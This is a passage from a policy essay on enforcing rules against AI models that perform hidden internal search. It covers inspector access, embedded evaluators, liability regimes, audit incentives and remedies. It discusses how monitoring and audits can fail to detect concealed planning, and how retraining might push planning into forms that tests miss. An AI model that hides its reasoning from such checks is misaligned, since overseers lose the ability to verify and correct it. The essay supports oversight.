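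The consequence of failing to rebut the presumption should therefore be one that a regulator could reasonably impose on a model that might be harmless. The hospital's supplier might have to keep a person in charge of final timetables, log the model's decisions and carry insurance. These duties protect patients whether or not the model searches, and they still let the developer sell its product.

Legislators would also have to design the rebuttal procedure. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), written for a California working group on AI policy, lists ways to exempt a model from a rule. The company can certify the claim itself, a third party can certify it, or a regulator can approve it, and the exemption can be temporary or permanent. An exemption for lack of internal search should probably be temporary and need a regulator's approval, because better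 tools may find search that today's tools miss.

### What inspectors would need to see

An inspector who wanted to challenge a developer's evidence would need much more than a conversation with the model:

- **Weights:** the exact version on sale, with the means to run it, record its activations and change them. Probes, patching and circuit tracing all depend on this.
- **Architecture:** the code that defines the model and the settings customers use, including how many times any layers repeat. Without these, nobody can check a depth figure.
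- **Training records:** tasks, rewards, computing logs and saved copies of the model from different stages. An inspector could compare copies to see when a suspected planning mechanism appeared.
- **Staff:** private interviews with the people who trained and tested the model, who know which experiments the company ran and which it dropped.

The last item needs legal protection. The developer of the earlier language model found no planning, but a single researcher tried a different probe and got a suspicious result. Weil and colleagues recommend protecting employees who report risks to public safety, even if the company has broken no law or internal policy. They point out that limiting protection to breaches of company policy would encourage companies to have weak policies.

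Some outsiders already have deep access to leading developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

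OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements are a good model for inspection, but neither would be enough for enforcement. If a company has to agree to the scope, it can keep a sensitive question out. Redaction is reasonable in a public report, since rivals would want to know a model's architecture, but the redacted detail could be what a regulator needs to check a depth limit. A regulator would need the unredacted report, a right of access that doesn't depend on the company's agreement, and the power to act on what it finds.

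The SAFE AI Act, still a draft bill in the US Congress, would come closer by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Even these evaluators could not certify the absence of search with today's tools, but they could check the facts behind a presumption, repeat the developer's tests and find out whether the developer had left out any unfavourable ones.

### Checking before release or paying for harm

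This inspection is expensive, and a legislature could instead make the developer pay for harm after it occurs. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) analyses this choice with a model of a regulator and a firm. A rule can apply to how the firm trains its algorithm, to the finished algorithm, or to the results of using it. The authorities can also check compliance at a later stage than the one the rule applies to.

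A depth cap applies before training, a ban on internal search applies to the finished model, and liability for injured patients applies to results. Gillis and colleagues see particular promise in rules on the finished algorithm, because a regulator can examine it before it does damage. Regulators can't do this with human decision-makers, since nobody can read a loan officer's decisions in advance.

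They also show why results can mislead. If a lender's customers default during an unexpected recession, the lender may have had a sensible algorithm and bad luck. Two hospitals could use identical scheduling models, and a patient might be harmed only at the one that had a flu outbreak. But their argument for checking the finished algorithm assumes that the check is affordable and informative. They warn that a regulator with limited resources may do better to judge results if examining a complex algorithm costs too much. Checking a model for internal search is both expensive and inconclusive.

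A compromise is to set a rule for the finished model but investigate only after an accident, though this means waiting until somebody has been hurt. The developer would have to preserve the weights, training records and test results of every version it sold. If a patient was injured, investigators could replay that day's inputs and see how the model reached its decision. They would have to explain only one output, which is far easier than proving that a model never plans.

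Courts can also assign liability without determining how the model reached its decision. Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. Suppose the scheduling model repeatedly postpones an urgent operation and the patient is harmed. The patient's lawyers would have to show that the model's decision caused the harm and, under most product liability laws, that the product was defective, but they would not have to prove that the model compared timetables internally.

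The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive takes roughly this approach. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software as a product. The court must presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Under the preamble, a claimant doesn't have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to establish that difficulty. The developer can rebut the presumption. It can also normally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That could be a strong defence for a company whose model contained search that no tool could find.

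The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. As with the EU directive, liability would not depend on whether a harmful decision came from planning or from a habit. Developers could also choose their own precautions, such as requiring a nurse to approve every postponement if that prevents more injuries than a year of interpretability research.

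Weil and colleagues argue for similar reasons that liability is well suited to uncertainty. They warn against giving companies a safe harbour, meaning protection from lawsuits if they meet certain standards, while nobody knows how large the risks are or which precautions work. A certificate of "no internal search" would be an especially bad safe harbour. If the certificate were wrong, the hospital might supervise the model less because of it, and the hospital's patients would have lost the right to compensation from the developer.

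Liability has its own limits. A company worth $5 billion that causes $50 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance helps, though Weil and colleagues stress that it should supplement clear liability, not replace it. Liability also works badly when victims can't trace their injuries. Nobody with asthma could show which Volkswagen made it worse, which is a good reason to regulate exhaust before cars are sold. And if people fear that a planning model could cause a disaster too large for any court to deal with, compensation afterwards doesn't address that fear.

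### Who gains from not looking

A ban on internal search would change what developers want to know about their own models. Suppose a developer thinks its model has an even chance of using internal search. If it does, a thorough investigation would detect the search four times in five, and the developer would then have to retrain the model for $100 million. The official audit would detect it only one time in ten, but the developer would then have to pay a $300 million fine as well as retrain the model.

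If the developer doesn't investigate, its expected cost is

0.5 × 0.1 × $400 million = $20 million.

If it does investigate, it will probably have to retrain, and it might still fail the audit because of search it missed. Assuming that retraining works, the expected cost is

(0.5 × 0.8 × $100 million) + (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × $400 million) = $44 million,

before it has paid a single investigator. The company that looks hardest pays more than twice as much.

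Looking for search becomes cheaper for a developer than not looking only if the official audit finds search more than a quarter of the time, or if the fine rises above $900 million. Contag and colleagues note that regulators have to rely on heavy fines because road-vehicle tests rarely expose hidden software. Heavy fines make some sense for deliberate cheating, but a huge fine for learned search would also fall on developers that had looked carefully and missed it.

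A legislature could reduce this problem by punishing concealment more than search. Developers would have to run a broad set of tests and report the results. A developer that reported search would have to add safeguards, while one that hid a result would face a large fine. This resembles the disclosure duty for emission software, and it gives developers much less reason to avoid finding out whether their models search.

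Auditors bring a similar problem if developers choose and pay them. A developer could prefer the firm with the least sensitive probe, or commission several audits and submit only the one it liked. If five auditors each have an 80% chance of detecting search, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one reports a clean result is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

There is good evidence that who hires the auditor matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was typically higher. In the experimental group, auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors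 reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

Regulators could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way, and require developers to disclose every audit they commission. But the repeated measurements in Gujarat worked because a second inspector could sample the same chimney and get a reliable answer. A second auditor who disagrees about internal search might just be using a different probe. Regulators could instead test auditors by secretly including small networks with known algorithms among the models they audit.

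### Remedies when the finding is uncertain

Volkswagen agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil payments, on top of a multi-billion-dollar settlement over its smaller diesel engines. According to the EPA's summary, regulators approved the first modification to the cars in January 2017, rejected another that September, and were still approving modifications in July 2018. Regulators could check these repairs by measuring the cars' exhaust. But a developer that retrained its model to remove internal search would have only the original, uncertain test to show that this had worked, and the retraining might have taught the model to plan in a form that the test misses.

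The proposed US bills include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. For internal search, a regulator would do better to match the remedy to the strength of the evidence. A suspicious probe result could lead to deeper inspection. If interventions confirmed that the model acted on hidden plans, the regulator could require human approval for important decisions. It could order withdrawal from the market only for models that had also behaved dangerously. Withdrawal would do little about a model whose weights were already public, since people could keep using their copies.

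Remedies also depend on the government's willingness to use them. Reichley (2026), in *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel 'defeat devices' raise pollution concern*, reports that the US Justice Department stopped criminal prosecutions over defeat devices in January 2026, and that in July President Trump pardoned nine people convicted of such crimes. One pardon involved a business that had taken in $4.3 million over two years by remotely disabling pollution monitoring software on trucks that were legal when they left the factory. The rule against defeat devices did not change. A ban on internal search would be even easier to neglect, because internal search is harder to measure than truck exhaust.

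### The case that enforcement would do more harm than good

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues broadly against trying to control which AI systems companies develop. Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, argues that the attempt would burden companies that obey the law and give everyone else "the illusion of safety without substance". Inspectors can look for uranium enrichment plants, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks from outside like one forecasting the weather. Model weights are easy to copy, and a company that disliked its supervisors could move abroad or publish its model. Koonin also argues that a country that held back its own developers would give up better medical care and scientific progress, and perhaps its lead over less accountable rivals.

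Some of this applies less to the hospital. A government can make rules for any model sold to its hospitals, wherever the developer trained it, and Koonin accepts that regulating domestic use of AI is workable. Someone who doubts bans can also favour bank-style supervision. Koonin sees merit in giving a government body confidential access to developers' safety records, but warns that the paperwork could turn into "compliance theater".

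The case against a flat ban on internal search is strong. The ban would remove the most capability from general-purpose models, where search is most useful, and honest developers would pay for investigations that careless ones skipped. To justify the ban, a regulator would need evidence that it prevents much more harm than limiting what models may do without approval, and no such evidence exists.

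The argument is weaker against inspection and presumptions that lead to moderate duties, because these can be useful even when nobody can be certain what a model is doing internally. Koonin also wants governments to fund interpretability research as a public good, since companies bear the cost while everyone shares the benefits. A ban on internal search would make public funding more necessary, because a developer would be paying for tools that could prove its own product illegal.
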